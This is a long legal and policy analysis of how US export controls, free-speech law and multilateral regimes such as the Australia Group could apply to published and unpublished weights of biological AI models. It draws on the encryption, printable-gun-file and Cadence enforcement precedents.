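The most recent decision came in August 2026, when the White House finished the voluntary testing framework that President Trump had ordered in June. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework asks for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are exempt. According to *China’s open-weight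 AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times), officials told American companies that the exemption covers Chinese open models too, although some in Washington have considered restricting them. Evo 2 would fall outside the framework because it is open and because it has nothing to do with hacking, and the second reason would probably exclude a closed genome model as well.

These accounts rely on people familiar with a private meeting. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework, so a developer of biological models could not check whether it mentioned biology.

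### Managed access

Managed access is a compromise between posting weights for everyone and keeping them secret. The developer decides who may use a model and for what. It might check a scientist's identity and employer, ask what the project is for, and send her the weights under an agreement not to share them. Or it might keep the weights on its own servers and let approved users send requests, so it can log what they do and cut them off. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that also works on biosecurity, has promoted managed access for biological design tools. RAND includes it in the first of four layers of defence, along with stronger model safeguards. The other three layers are keeping materials such as DNA away from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding to attacks and tracing who carried them out.

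Some researchers already do something similar. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes a way to screen DNA from mixed samples with Evo 2. The researchers kept their code and data private for biosecurity reasons and offered to share them with "appropriate individuals" after a review. Evo 2 itself remains open to everyone, so this restricts access only to what they added.

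Under managed access, a developer chooses its users or forbids them to pass on the weights. The model is then not available without restriction, so 734.7 does not apply. The developer has also chosen to restrict its results, so it loses the protection of 734.8. The table shows how the form of release affects what BIS can control.

| Form of release | Published under 734.7? | What BIS could control |
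|---|---|---|
| Free download for anyone | Yes | Nothing, unless it changes the exclusion |
| Paid download for any buyer, with no limit on sharing | Yes | Nothing, unless it changes the exclusion |
| Download for approved users only | Almost certainly not | Transfers of the weights abroad or to foreign persons |
| Use on the developer's servers | No | Transfers of the weights, and possibly use from abroad |

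If a general genome model lost the exclusion, its developer could usually still send it to a university in France or Brazil without a licence. But the developer would have to check each recipient, and BIS could restrict the model later. A university laboratory can avoid all of this by posting the weights publicly, which is riskier for biosecurity.

Under managed access, the developer knows its users by name, so BIS could block one suspicious institute without disturbing the rest, and the logs could give officials evidence that they would never get from a public download. BIS could encourage managed access by creating a licence exception for developers that vet their users and keep records to an agreed standard. Those developers could then serve foreign scientists without worrying that a new entry would suddenly cut them off. BIS would still have to decide which models were risky enough to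 need managed access, and as long as 734.7 stays as it is, a developer that disagreed could publish its model instead.

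## Encryption code and printable gun files: exceptions to the exclusion

BIS can rewrite the exclusion for published software that keeps Evo 2 outside the EAR. It has already made two exceptions, which appear in the same section of the eCFR. Some encryption software and some files for making guns stay under control even after someone publishes them. Neither exception concerned AI, but they show how BIS could keep control of model weights that a developer has put online. People have also challenged both kinds of control in court on free speech grounds, under the First Amendment.

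### Encryption source code

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the department refused him permission to share either the source code or the academic paper that described it, and he sued.

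In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein. It found that cryptographers write source code for each other to read, and use it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work, so the code was expressive even though a computer could also run it. The panel objected that he needed a licence before he could publish, that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse one, and that he had no quick way to challenge their decisions in court. It took no position on object code. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that source code is a tool for building an encryption machine.

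The opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein. Krause (2026), however, writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an appeals court opinion on gun files, that the rehearing was withdrawn as moot. Judges and lawyers still cite *Bernstein* for its reasoning.

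*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has legal force in the states the Sixth Circuit covers. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But it said the government could regulate what code does if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed.

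A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit used the same standard to uphold a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the ban applied because of what the software did, not what it expressed. The court also presumed that the First Amendment covers object code when one programmer sends it to another, which makes *Corley* a more useful precedent than *Bernstein* for someone who wants to publish weights.

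Encryption software is still on the control list, under ECCN 5D002, but a developer can now publish the source code without a licence. Since 2021, the developer has had to notify BIS and the National Security Agency only if the code uses "non-standard" cryptography, which roughly means methods that are secret or that no recognised standards body has approved. The developer emails them the web address or a copy of the code and does not have to wait for a reply. Published object code stops being controlled only if its source code also meets these conditions.

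BIS could apply both features to biological models. It could ask for notice only about models with unfamiliar abilities, and it could let developers publish weights freely only if they also publish human-readable material, such as the training code and a list of datasets. Arc would have met the second condition, since it put Evo 2's code and training data online with the weights.

### Files for printing guns

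Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number that anyone with a 3D printer can make. The company first posted its files in 2012 and 2013, and the State Department made it take them down. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, covers the dispute, the company's settlement with the department, and a later conflict with New Jersey.

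The federal government then moved many firearms from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Control List. Under BIS's usual rules, gun files would have escaped control as soon as someone posted them. In January 2020, BIS added paragraph (c) to section 734.7 to prevent this, citing national security and foreign policy in the Federal Register. The paragraph keeps controls on software or technology for producing a listed firearm, or its frame or receiver, if someone posts it online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine.

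BIS treats posting a printable gun file online as a release to every country, so the publisher needs a licence first. No licence exception applies, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). BIS also reads "ready for insertion" broadly, to include any type of file that a program can convert into instructions for making the gun.

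A group of states sued to keep the files under the State Department's stricter rules. The Ninth Circuit ended the case in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the government's decision to move the files to the Commerce Department. A Federal Register notice (2021) then directed publishers to send questions about such files to Commerce.

Paragraph (c) applies only to posting on the internet, and the same limit would leave a serious gap in a rule about model weights. When New Jersey threatened to sue Defense Distributed in 2018, the company took its files down and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. It has also distributed files at a library in Austin. Section 734.7 counts material in a public library collection as published, so a laboratory could get around an internet-only rule by leaving a hard drive at a public library.

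Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses those outside the United States, which resembles managed access. But the company's lawyers write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) that people had downloaded the earlier files millions of times.

The closest biological equivalent of a gun file is probably the DNA sequence of a listed virus, in a format that a synthesiser can use. BIS has not made published sequences an exception to the exclusion. A genome model is more like a program that can design thousands of machines, a few of which might be guns. Paragraph (c) is therefore a good precedent for controlling a model that a laboratory built to redesign one listed virus, but a weak one for controlling Evo 2.

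### Are weights speech?

In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute printable gun files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. Judge Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment can protect code that communicates ideas, but not "purely functional" code. Anyone who claims First Amendment protection must show that the restricted use of the code is expressive.

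The court listed five things to consider. The table applies them to Bernstein's code and to Evo 2.

| Question | Snuffle source code | Evo 2's weights |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of code is it? | Text in a programming language | Billions of numbers |
| How do people use it? | They read it, test it and run it | They run it or train it further |
| Who communicates with whom? | One cryptographer with another | Mostly a developer with a computer, though scientists exchange copies |
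| What is it for? | Explaining an algorithm and encrypting messages | Scoring and writing DNA sequences |
| What does it communicate? | How the algorithm works | Very little that anyone can read directly |

On this test, Evo 2's weights look mostly functional. Krause compares code to navigational charts, which courts have treated as tools like a compass, while treating a book about mushrooms differently. But the Third Circuit did not apply its five questions in detail even to the gun files. It dismissed the case because Defense Distributed had not explained what its files contained or how people used them, and had turned down a chance to add those facts. A developer who explained how scientists study and compare weights might do better. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances, since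 the court accepted that some code is speech.

Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that weights are generally not speech. Source code can tell a programmer how a model works, but even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing by looking at its weights. He considers the argument that weights are scientific data because they compress what a model has learned, but replies that people mainly use them to make a computer do something. That is usually true of genome models too, although biologists may also analyse one with other software to learn about DNA.

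Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions. A person might publish weights as a protest against regulation, or a restriction might stop people from using a model they have a right to use. He thinks the second problem is small for chatbots, since most people use them over the internet. It could be larger in biology, where scientists often download a model to run it on private data or train it further.

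Scholars also disagree about whether a model's outputs are speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects outputs because Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and because developers make expressive choices about training data and safeguards. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model intends nothing, so its outputs are not speech and users have no speech right to receive them. Both sides have chatbots in mind. Arc made a choice of the kind Barthold describes when it left some viruses out of Evo 2's training data, but it did so for safety, and it is hard to see what opinion the choice expressed. A Lawfare essay that argues for strict review of rules on language models defines such models as ones trained on speech, and gives protein folding as an example of something else a model can learn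 from.

Two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, a federal court in Florida adopted its five questions in another case. The Supreme Court may change the test, however, because Blackman and Flores have asked it to hear the gun case. They argue that the Third Circuit's approach conflicts with *Junger*, and that courts should treat code that communicates something as speech and consider its function only when deciding whether the government may restrict it. They also argue that gun files merely store information and cannot run by themselves. Model weights also do nothing until another program loads them.

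The petition in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* reached the Supreme Court in August (Supreme Court docket, 2026). In September the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). As of late 2026, the Court does not appear to have decided whether to take the case. A win for Defense Distributed would help developers who want to publish weights, but they would still have to show that weights communicate something.

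### A licence before publication

If weights are not speech, a court would uphold almost any reasonable rule about them. If they are speech, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule aimed at what the weights do, as in *Junger* and *Corley*. A rule aimed at the ideas in them would face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

A licence requirement also raises a problem because courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak. The Third Circuit did not decide this question, but it was central to Bernstein. The Bernstein panel's complaints about discretion and court review would apply to much of BIS's licensing system, which gives applicants no right to sue over a missed deadline.

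Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) finds that courts usually defer to export agencies, as the Ninth Circuit did in its 2021 decision on gun files. But Bernstein and Junger made constitutional claims, and courts can hear those even when they cannot review an agency's ordinary decisions. Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion for published software as reflecting First Amendment values. Legion LegalTech raised a related claim in its abandoned lawsuit over the June 2026 order.

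The free-speech objection is strongest for university scientists. If a laboratory reports that its model predicts harmful mutations but can't release the weights, other scientists have to take much of the result on trust. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argues that export controls on AI models repeat the mistake of the encryption rules. Because a public website reaches every country at once, a laboratory that couldn't get an export licence to post its weights would also lose the easiest way of sharing them within the US.

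The government's best reply is that the rule would restrict only a file that people run. The laboratory could still publish its paper, methods and source code, and criticise the rule. Other scientists could check the results through managed access. In Bernstein's case, the State Department had also blocked the paper, which is much harder to defend. Krause also cites the law professor Orin Kerr's point that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach bank robbery but is not therefore speech. Similarly, a release of weights is not always speech just because scientists can learn something from them.

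This reply is convincing for a rule covering specialised models that redesign a listed virus, but much less so for one covering every large genome model, because most of the research that rule delayed would have nothing to do with weapons. Since courts disagree about how the First Amendment applies to code, BIS would be wise to write a rule that could survive intermediate scrutiny.

### Notification on release

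One possible rule would copy the encryption arrangement. A developer could publish a biological model without a licence if, on the day of release, it sent BIS and CAISI the web address, a description of the training data and the results of any safety tests. The rule might cover models trained on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations, and smaller models trained on restricted pathogen data.

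BIS would have to put biological AI models on the control list before a notification rule like the one for encryption code gave their developers much reason to comply. A developer of listed encryption software has a reason to send the notification email, because the software otherwise stays under export controls and may need a licence. An unlisted genome model rarely needs a licence, so its developer would lose little by ignoring the rule.

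Notification would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, since nobody would have to wait for permission to publish. A developer might object to describing its data, but that is a much smaller burden than the one Bernstein faced. Notification would also suit BIS, which has few biologists, because it would get a list of the most important open models and CAISI could test the ones that looked worrying.

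Thousands of people might have the weights by the time CAISI found that a model could redesign a toxin. Officials reviewing encryption code received a finished method they could study, whereas a genome model's abilities also depend on how people later train it. Requiring 30 days' notice before publication would give CAISI time to run some tests, but it would also delay publication and make the rule more like a licence requirement. BIS would also have to amend the exclusion for fundamental research, which covers many academic models before publication.

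### A narrow carve-out for defined models

The other possible rule would copy paragraph (c). BIS would list a type of model, such as one specially designed to predict which changes help a virus listed in 1C351 escape the immune system. The weights would remain subject to the EAR even after publication, whether the developer posts them online or gives them out on a hard drive. The developer would need a licence before releasing them to the public.

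New Jersey's law suggests how precise the definition would have to be. Defense Distributed argued that the law was too vague because it covered files that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun, and a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The Third Circuit rejected this argument because the law covered a narrow class of files and a jury could decide, as a question of fact, whether a file would make a gun. BIS could defend "specially designed" in much the same way. It would have more trouble defending "may be used to design a virus", since what a general model can do depends heavily on the user's skill and data.

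The licensing procedure would matter as much as the definition. To answer the objections in Bernstein, BIS would need to publish its criteria, decide by a fixed date and give written reasons. Prompt review by a court would help most, but Congress would probably have to authorize it.

BIS would also need a separate policy for applications to publish. A licence to post weights online would let them reach every country, including those for which BIS normally refuses licences. If BIS judged each application by the worst destination, it would refuse nearly all of them, and the licence requirement would amount to a ban. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would ask why a milder rule was not enough. BIS could answer by letting developers share the weights under managed access without a licence, and by exempting models that perform no better than those already online.

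A carve-out would apply to only a few models, and BIS could write one only after learning of a dangerous type of model. It could learn of such types through notification. If several notices described models that could redesign listed toxins, BIS could have CAISI test them and then write a carve-out for later models of the same type.

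## Biological models made outside the United States

A licence requirement for biological models, or an exception to the exclusion for published software, would apply only to models under US jurisdiction. Developers in China, the United Kingdom and other countries also build biological models, and a laboratory that can't get an American model may be able to use one of theirs. How well a US control would work therefore depends partly on how good those models are and whether other governments would restrict them.

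### Three models and their rivals

xTrimoPGLM is a protein language model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It has about 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about a trillion tokens. The formula that BIS used to explain training compute gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10¹¹⁺¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations

The Chinese model xTrimoPGLM was trained with about six times the compute at which the 2023 executive order required developers of biological models to report, and more than half the compute used for the largest version of ESM3, its closest American counterpart. Its developers described it in 2023, a year before ESM3 appeared. BioMap has since put weights online, including a compressed copy of the largest version.

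Protenix, from the Chinese company ByteDance, predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Anyone can download its weights, and companies may use them commercially. It follows the design of AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind developed in London with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. DeepMind gives AlphaFold 3's weights only to academic researchers who apply for them and agree not to use them commercially. DeepMind's parent company is American, but American ownership alone does not bring a British-made model under the EAR, because whether the rules apply depends mostly on the item rather than its owner.

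Structure predictors can be compared fairly because their predictions can all be checked against shapes that scientists have measured. In FoldBench, a 2025 benchmark, AlphaFold 3 was the most accurate on most tasks. Protenix and two open American models, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, scored somewhat lower and close to one another. A US control on structure predictors of that generation would have denied foreign users very little.

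The evidence on protein language models is weaker. xTrimoPGLM's developers reported that it beat ESM-2, an older American model, on most of their tests. There appears to be no independent comparison of xTrimoPGLM's largest version with the largest ESM3, and no public benchmark that ranks American and foreign models on the tasks that worry biosecurity researchers, such as redesigning a toxin to get past DNA suppliers' screening. Rankings of Chinese and American chatbots can't fill this gap because they mostly measure skills such as coding and mathematics.

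None of these three models could replace Evo 2, because none generates genomes. But foreign laboratories can download Evo 2, so they don't need a replacement.

### The three factors in section 1758

Before listing an emerging technology under section 1758, the government must consider three factors. According to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, these include the technology's development in foreign countries and the effect of controls on its development in the United States. Curtin and colleagues say the third is how effectively controls would limit the technology's spread. Because the agencies only have to consider these factors, a strong foreign rival does not automatically rule out a listing.

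If BIS wanted to list all large protein language models, development abroad would count heavily against listing them, because a Chinese team that included the company BioMap had trained xTrimoPGLM, a model with 100 billion parameters, by 2023. The control could also seriously affect American developers, who would need licences to share unpublished weights with many foreign customers, and perhaps with some of their own staff, while BioMap could supply the same customers freely. The control would probably not be very effective, since a foreign user could download xTrimoPGLM or a smaller American model that was already public.

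A narrow listing would do better on all three. If BIS listed only models specially designed to predict which changes help a listed virus escape the immune system, few American developers would need licences. Some of those models would also depend on unpublished laboratory data, which a foreign team couldn't copy from a website. But BIS would still need to find out whether foreign laboratories had similar data, and a government laboratory working on dangerous viruses might not reveal what it had.

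The agencies have to make these judgements only for listings under section 1758. BIS could instead use its general powers, as it did for laboratory instruments in 2025.

### The foreign-availability procedure

The EAR also have a procedure for removing a control when foreign suppliers have made it pointless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lets a company request removal at any time. If BIS has refused the company a licence on national security grounds, the company also has 90 days to ask BIS to reconsider. An advisory committee or the Commerce Secretary can also raise the issue.

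Suppose BIS lists protein models that can redesign toxins, and then refuses to let an American company send one to China. The company argues that xTrimoPGLM is just as good. BIS would apply four criteria:

| Criterion | What it means | Would xTrimoPGLM meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Yes, because its developers are in China |
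| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Probably |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the US control ineffective | Yes, if quality is comparable, since users can copy the file |
| Comparable quality | The item matches in function, technical approach, performance and anything else that led to the control | Unknown until someone tests both models |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts an assessment once it has enough evidence that foreign availability may exist. The company could submit catalogues, manuals, technical articles, photographs or sworn statements. BIS also gives the example of an advertisement showing that the item is for sale in a foreign country. Such evidence suits machines well. A Chinese brochure for a cytometer with 64 channels, like the one the US-China Business Council described, would be strong evidence of comparable quality.

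A brochure would prove much less about a model, because the Chinese developer might advertise the number of parameters but is unlikely to advertise that the model can redesign toxins. If the weights are public, the American company or CAISI could test the model. CAISI has experience testing foreign models, since it published an evaluation of chatbots from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but it has no experience comparing biological design tools. If the developer of the biological model keeps the weights private, the American company may have no way to prove its case.

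The Commerce Secretary has four months to decide on a company's claim that an item is available from foreign suppliers. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary removes the national security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can keep the control anyway, but must then negotiate with the suppliers' governments to end the availability. Those negotiations could not achieve much for a free model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

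The procedure applies only to the extent that BIS controls an item for national security. It would cover the laboratory instruments in 3A069, but not a model that BIS listed only to stop the spread of biological weapons. It would not have covered the 2025 entry for model weights either, because BIS based that entry on regional stability and anti-terrorism. BIS's reason for a control can therefore determine whether developers can use the procedure to challenge it.

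The procedure is also out of date. It is based on the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, and refers to COCOM, a Cold War export control body that closed in 1994. The procedure's list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO allies. It is hard to know how BIS would handle a claim about a protein model under these rules.

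### How the Australia Group agrees on a control

The most direct answer to foreign competition is to persuade other governments to adopt the same control, which for biology is normally done through the Australia Group. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) explains that the group began in 1985, after a United Nations investigation into chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war found that some of the ingredients and equipment had come from Western countries. It began covering biological weapons in 1991. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, with Australia as permanent chair.

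The group's members agree on common lists without a treaty, put them into their own laws and decide for themselves whether to license each export. For example, the UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) uses the letter A to mark entries that come from the group.

Members usually meet twice a year. Technical experts discuss new technologies, while licensing and policy officials negotiate changes to the lists. Every change needs consensus, so any one country can block it. Members can also provisionally accept a change at a meeting under a silence procedure, and the change becomes final if nobody objects by a set date.

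The group adopted the gene design software entry this way, nine months after BIS proposed it. That is fast for an international agreement, but the members already controlled the machines that the software runs. The US government can be slow to put the group's decisions into law. In December 2024, BIS implemented decisions from four meetings, the earliest held in February 2023.

Agreement on AI models would probably take longer than agreement on the software did. Brockmann writes that emerging technologies are hard to define while their technical features are still changing. Governments may also want to protect their own research and industry, or disagree about the danger. Many governments prefer to warn companies and universities about the risks, and to use catch-all controls when they suspect a buyer wants a weapon. Even so, Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has agreed on list changes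 more consistently than the other export control groups.

One advantage of the Australia Group is that Russia is not a member, so it can't veto a proposal. Countries outside the group can adopt its lists voluntarily, and many do, but only Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro had formally promised to follow its rules by June 2026. China is not a member either, and it has sponsored UN resolutions on the peaceful use of technology that criticise export control groups that choose their own members. Adding biological models to the group's lists could therefore bind developers in London, Paris and Tokyo while leaving the Chinese companies BioMap and ByteDance free to export.

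### What the group has done about AI

The Australia Group has discussed AI but has not announced a control on it. After its July 2025 meeting in Sydney, the group reported that members had discussed emerging technologies, including AI, and "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2025). It used the same words after its June 2026 meeting in Paris (Australia Group, 2026). Both statements also mention changes to the group's lists, but neither links those changes to AI. The members' discussions are confidential, so a member may have proposed something more specific.

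The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), dated 1 October, contains only one software entry, for gene design software. The entry covers software designed for the synthesisers the group controls, so it has broadened as the group has controlled more machines. An older version of the list covered machines that could make DNA strands longer than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5 per cent. The 2025 list covers machines designed to make strands longer than 500 letters and has no error limit. The software entry still does not cover stand-alone protein or genome models.

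A separate part of the list covers technology "directly associated with" listed pathogens and toxins, to the extent that national law permits. This wording is looser than the American test of whether technology is "peculiarly responsible" for an item. A member could perhaps apply the looser wording to model weights tuned on unpublished data about a listed virus, but the list does not mention weights, and other members might disagree.

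The EU, the United Kingdom and Japan do not appear to have listed biological AI models on their own either. Brockmann and Héau (2025) explain in *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* that controls on software usually depend on a specific technical capability, or on whether the software was specially designed or modified for work on another controlled item. A European laboratory's general protein model would therefore probably need no licence, unless the laboratory had reason to suspect that a customer wanted it for weapons.

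The group also exempts software in the public domain. If its members agreed on an entry for biological models, openly published weights would still be exempt unless the members also changed that rule. A US exception that kept some published weights under export control would therefore go further than the group's current rules, and developers abroad could still publish similar models.

### Matching controls among a few allies

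BIS can ask a few countries with important developers to adopt the same control through their own laws, instead of acting alone or waiting for 43 members to agree. In September 2024, BIS listed quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment after several allies had adopted or planned similar controls. It also created a licence exception for exports to countries with equivalent rules, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them.

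A similar arrangement for biological models would need the United Kingdom above all, because DeepMind is based there. Canada, Japan and the EU countries with strong laboratories would be useful too. A small group could agree on details that might hold up a larger one, such as how to test a model and which results would require a licence. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute could perhaps share the testing.

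The approach makes less sense for biology than it did for quantum computers. Russia can block new controls in the main international group that covers quantum computers, but it has no veto in the Australia Group. Brockmann warns that the United States may be moving away from multilateral controls towards acting alone or with a few partners, which could weaken a group that still works fairly well. BIS could limit the damage by starting with a few allies and then proposing the same entry to the whole group.

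### What delay can achieve

Critics of unilateral controls argue that they merely send users to foreign suppliers. In biology, this could make misuse harder to detect. An American company that serves foreign laboratories under managed access can log what they do and report suspicious requests. It can no longer do so if those laboratories switch to a model they download from China.

Supporters reply that a control can still be worthwhile if it keeps the best models from dangerous users for a while. AlphaFold 3 gives some idea of how long that might be. DeepMind published its method in May 2024 but at first withheld the code and weights. By the end of that year, groups in China and the United States had released their own versions. These were not quite as accurate in the 2025 benchmark, so withholding the weights preserved some advantage, but only for particularly skilled or demanding users.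 A company that also kept its method and training data secret could expect competitors to take longer to match its model.

A delay of a few months could still matter if governments and others used it to strengthen defences, but it would do much less good otherwise. If CAISI found that a new American model could defeat DNA suppliers' improved screening software, a temporary control would give the suppliers time to update the software again before the weights spread.

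The effect of an export control also depends on who might misuse the model. A rival state's weapons programme might want the best model available, so losing access could slow its work, though a country with strong developers of its own can eventually catch up. A small group planning an attack needs only a model that is good enough, and if one is free to download from any country, the American control achieves almost nothing against that group.

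The case for the United States acting alone is therefore strongest when an American model has a dangerous ability that no freely downloadable model shares. Before imposing a control, BIS could have CAISI compare the model with the best downloadable models, both foreign and American, and repeat the comparison every six months. If a downloadable model matched that ability, BIS could lift the control without waiting for a company to file a claim under the old foreign-availability rules.

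## The Cadence case and the policing of intangible transfers

Even a temporary control on a biological model works only if developers expect BIS to find out when they break it. BIS does not appear to have brought a case over the weights of any AI model. The closest precedent involves Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software for designing computer chips. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export law, because its products had reached a Chinese military university.

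### What reached the university

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha answers to China's Central Military Commission. In February 2015 BIS put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. BIS listed NUDT because it had used American parts in supercomputers that US officials believed could simulate nuclear explosions. That day, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to NUDT would now need licences. Cadence never applied for one, and its Chinese subsidiary kept supplying NUDT under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center (CSCC).

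The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 exports between 2015 and 2020:

| What Cadence supplied | Exports | Value | How NUDT got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million | Installation on campus |
| Hardware, lent, with some software | 22 | $9.9 million | Installation on campus |
| Chip design software | 17 | $2.6 million | Downloads, with licence keys sent by email |
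| Chip design technology | 7 | $10.8 million | Downloads |
| Total | 56 | $45.3 million | |

Hardware made up about 70 per cent of the value, so this was only partly a case about intangible transfers.

None of the items was tightly controlled. Some were EAR99, and the rest came under entries that rarely require a licence for an ordinary Chinese customer. Cadence needed licences because of who the buyer was. Similarly, the developer of a protein model with unpublished weights would need a licence to send them to NUDT, even if no entry on the control list covered the model.

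### How the case came to light

In mid-2020 BIS tightened its rules on military customers, and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed the company's buyers in China. They found no public record that CSCC existed. Cadence's files listed NUDT email addresses for its contacts at CSCC and showed Cadence hardware on NUDT's campus. The company dropped CSCC as a customer that September.

Cadence then let CSCC hand its contracts to Phytium, a chip company with close ties to NUDT, and transferred software and technology to Phytium until February 2021. This broke a separate rule against dealing in items known to have been exported illegally. An American who helped a foreign institute run AI model weights, knowing they had been exported illegally, might break the same rule.

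According to the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025), BIS subpoenaed Cadence in February 2021, and a grand jury subpoenaed it in November 2023. The agreement does not appear to explain what first made BIS suspicious. Cadence got no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not reported itself to the department in time.

Once the investigation began, investigators had many records to draw on, including Cadence's contracts, expense reports and service records. In 2015 Cadence's head of sales in China had told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to name NUDT only in Chinese characters. The customer database listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the NUDT campus. In April 2020 a credit manager remarked that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to it.

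The law was also fairly simple to apply. NUDT was on a public list, so nobody had to prove what harm it could do with the software. BIS could bring a similar case over a biological model without testing the model.

### Penalties and strict liability

Reports of the Cadence penalty give different totals because the two agencies credited part of each other's fines. The criminal side came to $117.8 million, made up of a $72.5 million fine and the forfeiture of $45.3 million. BIS added a civil penalty of $95.3 million. The Justice Department then credited $24.8 million and BIS credited $47.7 million:

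$117.8m + $95.3m − $24.8m − $47.7m = $140.6m

Cadence gave investors the same net figure, which is about three times the value of the exports. The company also agreed to three years' probation and two internal audits, whose results it must send to BIS.

To convict a company of an export crime, prosecutors must show that it broke the law wilfully, but BIS can impose a civil penalty without showing this. Three of its 61 charges against Cadence concerned downloads that BIS did not allege the company knew about. Between 2016 and 2021, gaps in Cadence's systems let the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC and the Russian company Mikron download software after BIS had listed the companies. They never received the licence keys for most of what they downloaded. Model weights usually need no key, so one mistaken download can give the recipient a working model.

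Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum criminal penalty for each violation is a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. Prosecutors charged Cadence with conspiracy instead, which allowed a fine of up to twice the gain from the crime. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of twice the value of the transaction and a flat amount that rises with inflation, which was $374,474 in 2025. BIS can also revoke an exporter's licences or bar it from exporting.

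Because penalties can be set at twice the value of the transaction, a company with large sales can face large penalties. A laboratory that gives a model to a colleague has no sale price to double, so the flat amount would probably apply. If the laboratory sent the weights to three listed institutes, its university would then face at most about $1.1 million in civil penalties.

### A file with no customs record

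Suppose a university group in Ohio has tuned a protein model on unpublished virus data and has agreed with a sponsor to keep the weights private. A postdoctoral researcher sends them to a friend at a Chinese institute on the Entity List. The file is 13.8 gigabytes, the same size as one of the smaller versions of Evo 2. On a connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes less than two minutes:

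13.8 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second ≈ 110 seconds

Nobody pays for the file or installs anything, and exporters do not submit customs records for electronic transfers, so BIS would have to learn of the transfer some other way.

**Voluntary disclosure** could give BIS the most information, because the university can identify the file, the sender and the recipient. But someone there has to notice the transfer and realise that it needed a licence, and the group's leader might know about the friend but not about the Entity List.

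Access logs could show which account copied the weights, when, and to what IP address. Cadence's download records helped to link CSCC to Phytium because users had registered with Phytium email addresses. Logs are less useful if several people share an account or the recipient hides their location. They also don't record copies made after the download, so if a researcher downloads the weights to a laptop for ordinary work and later puts them on a USB drive, the server records only the download.

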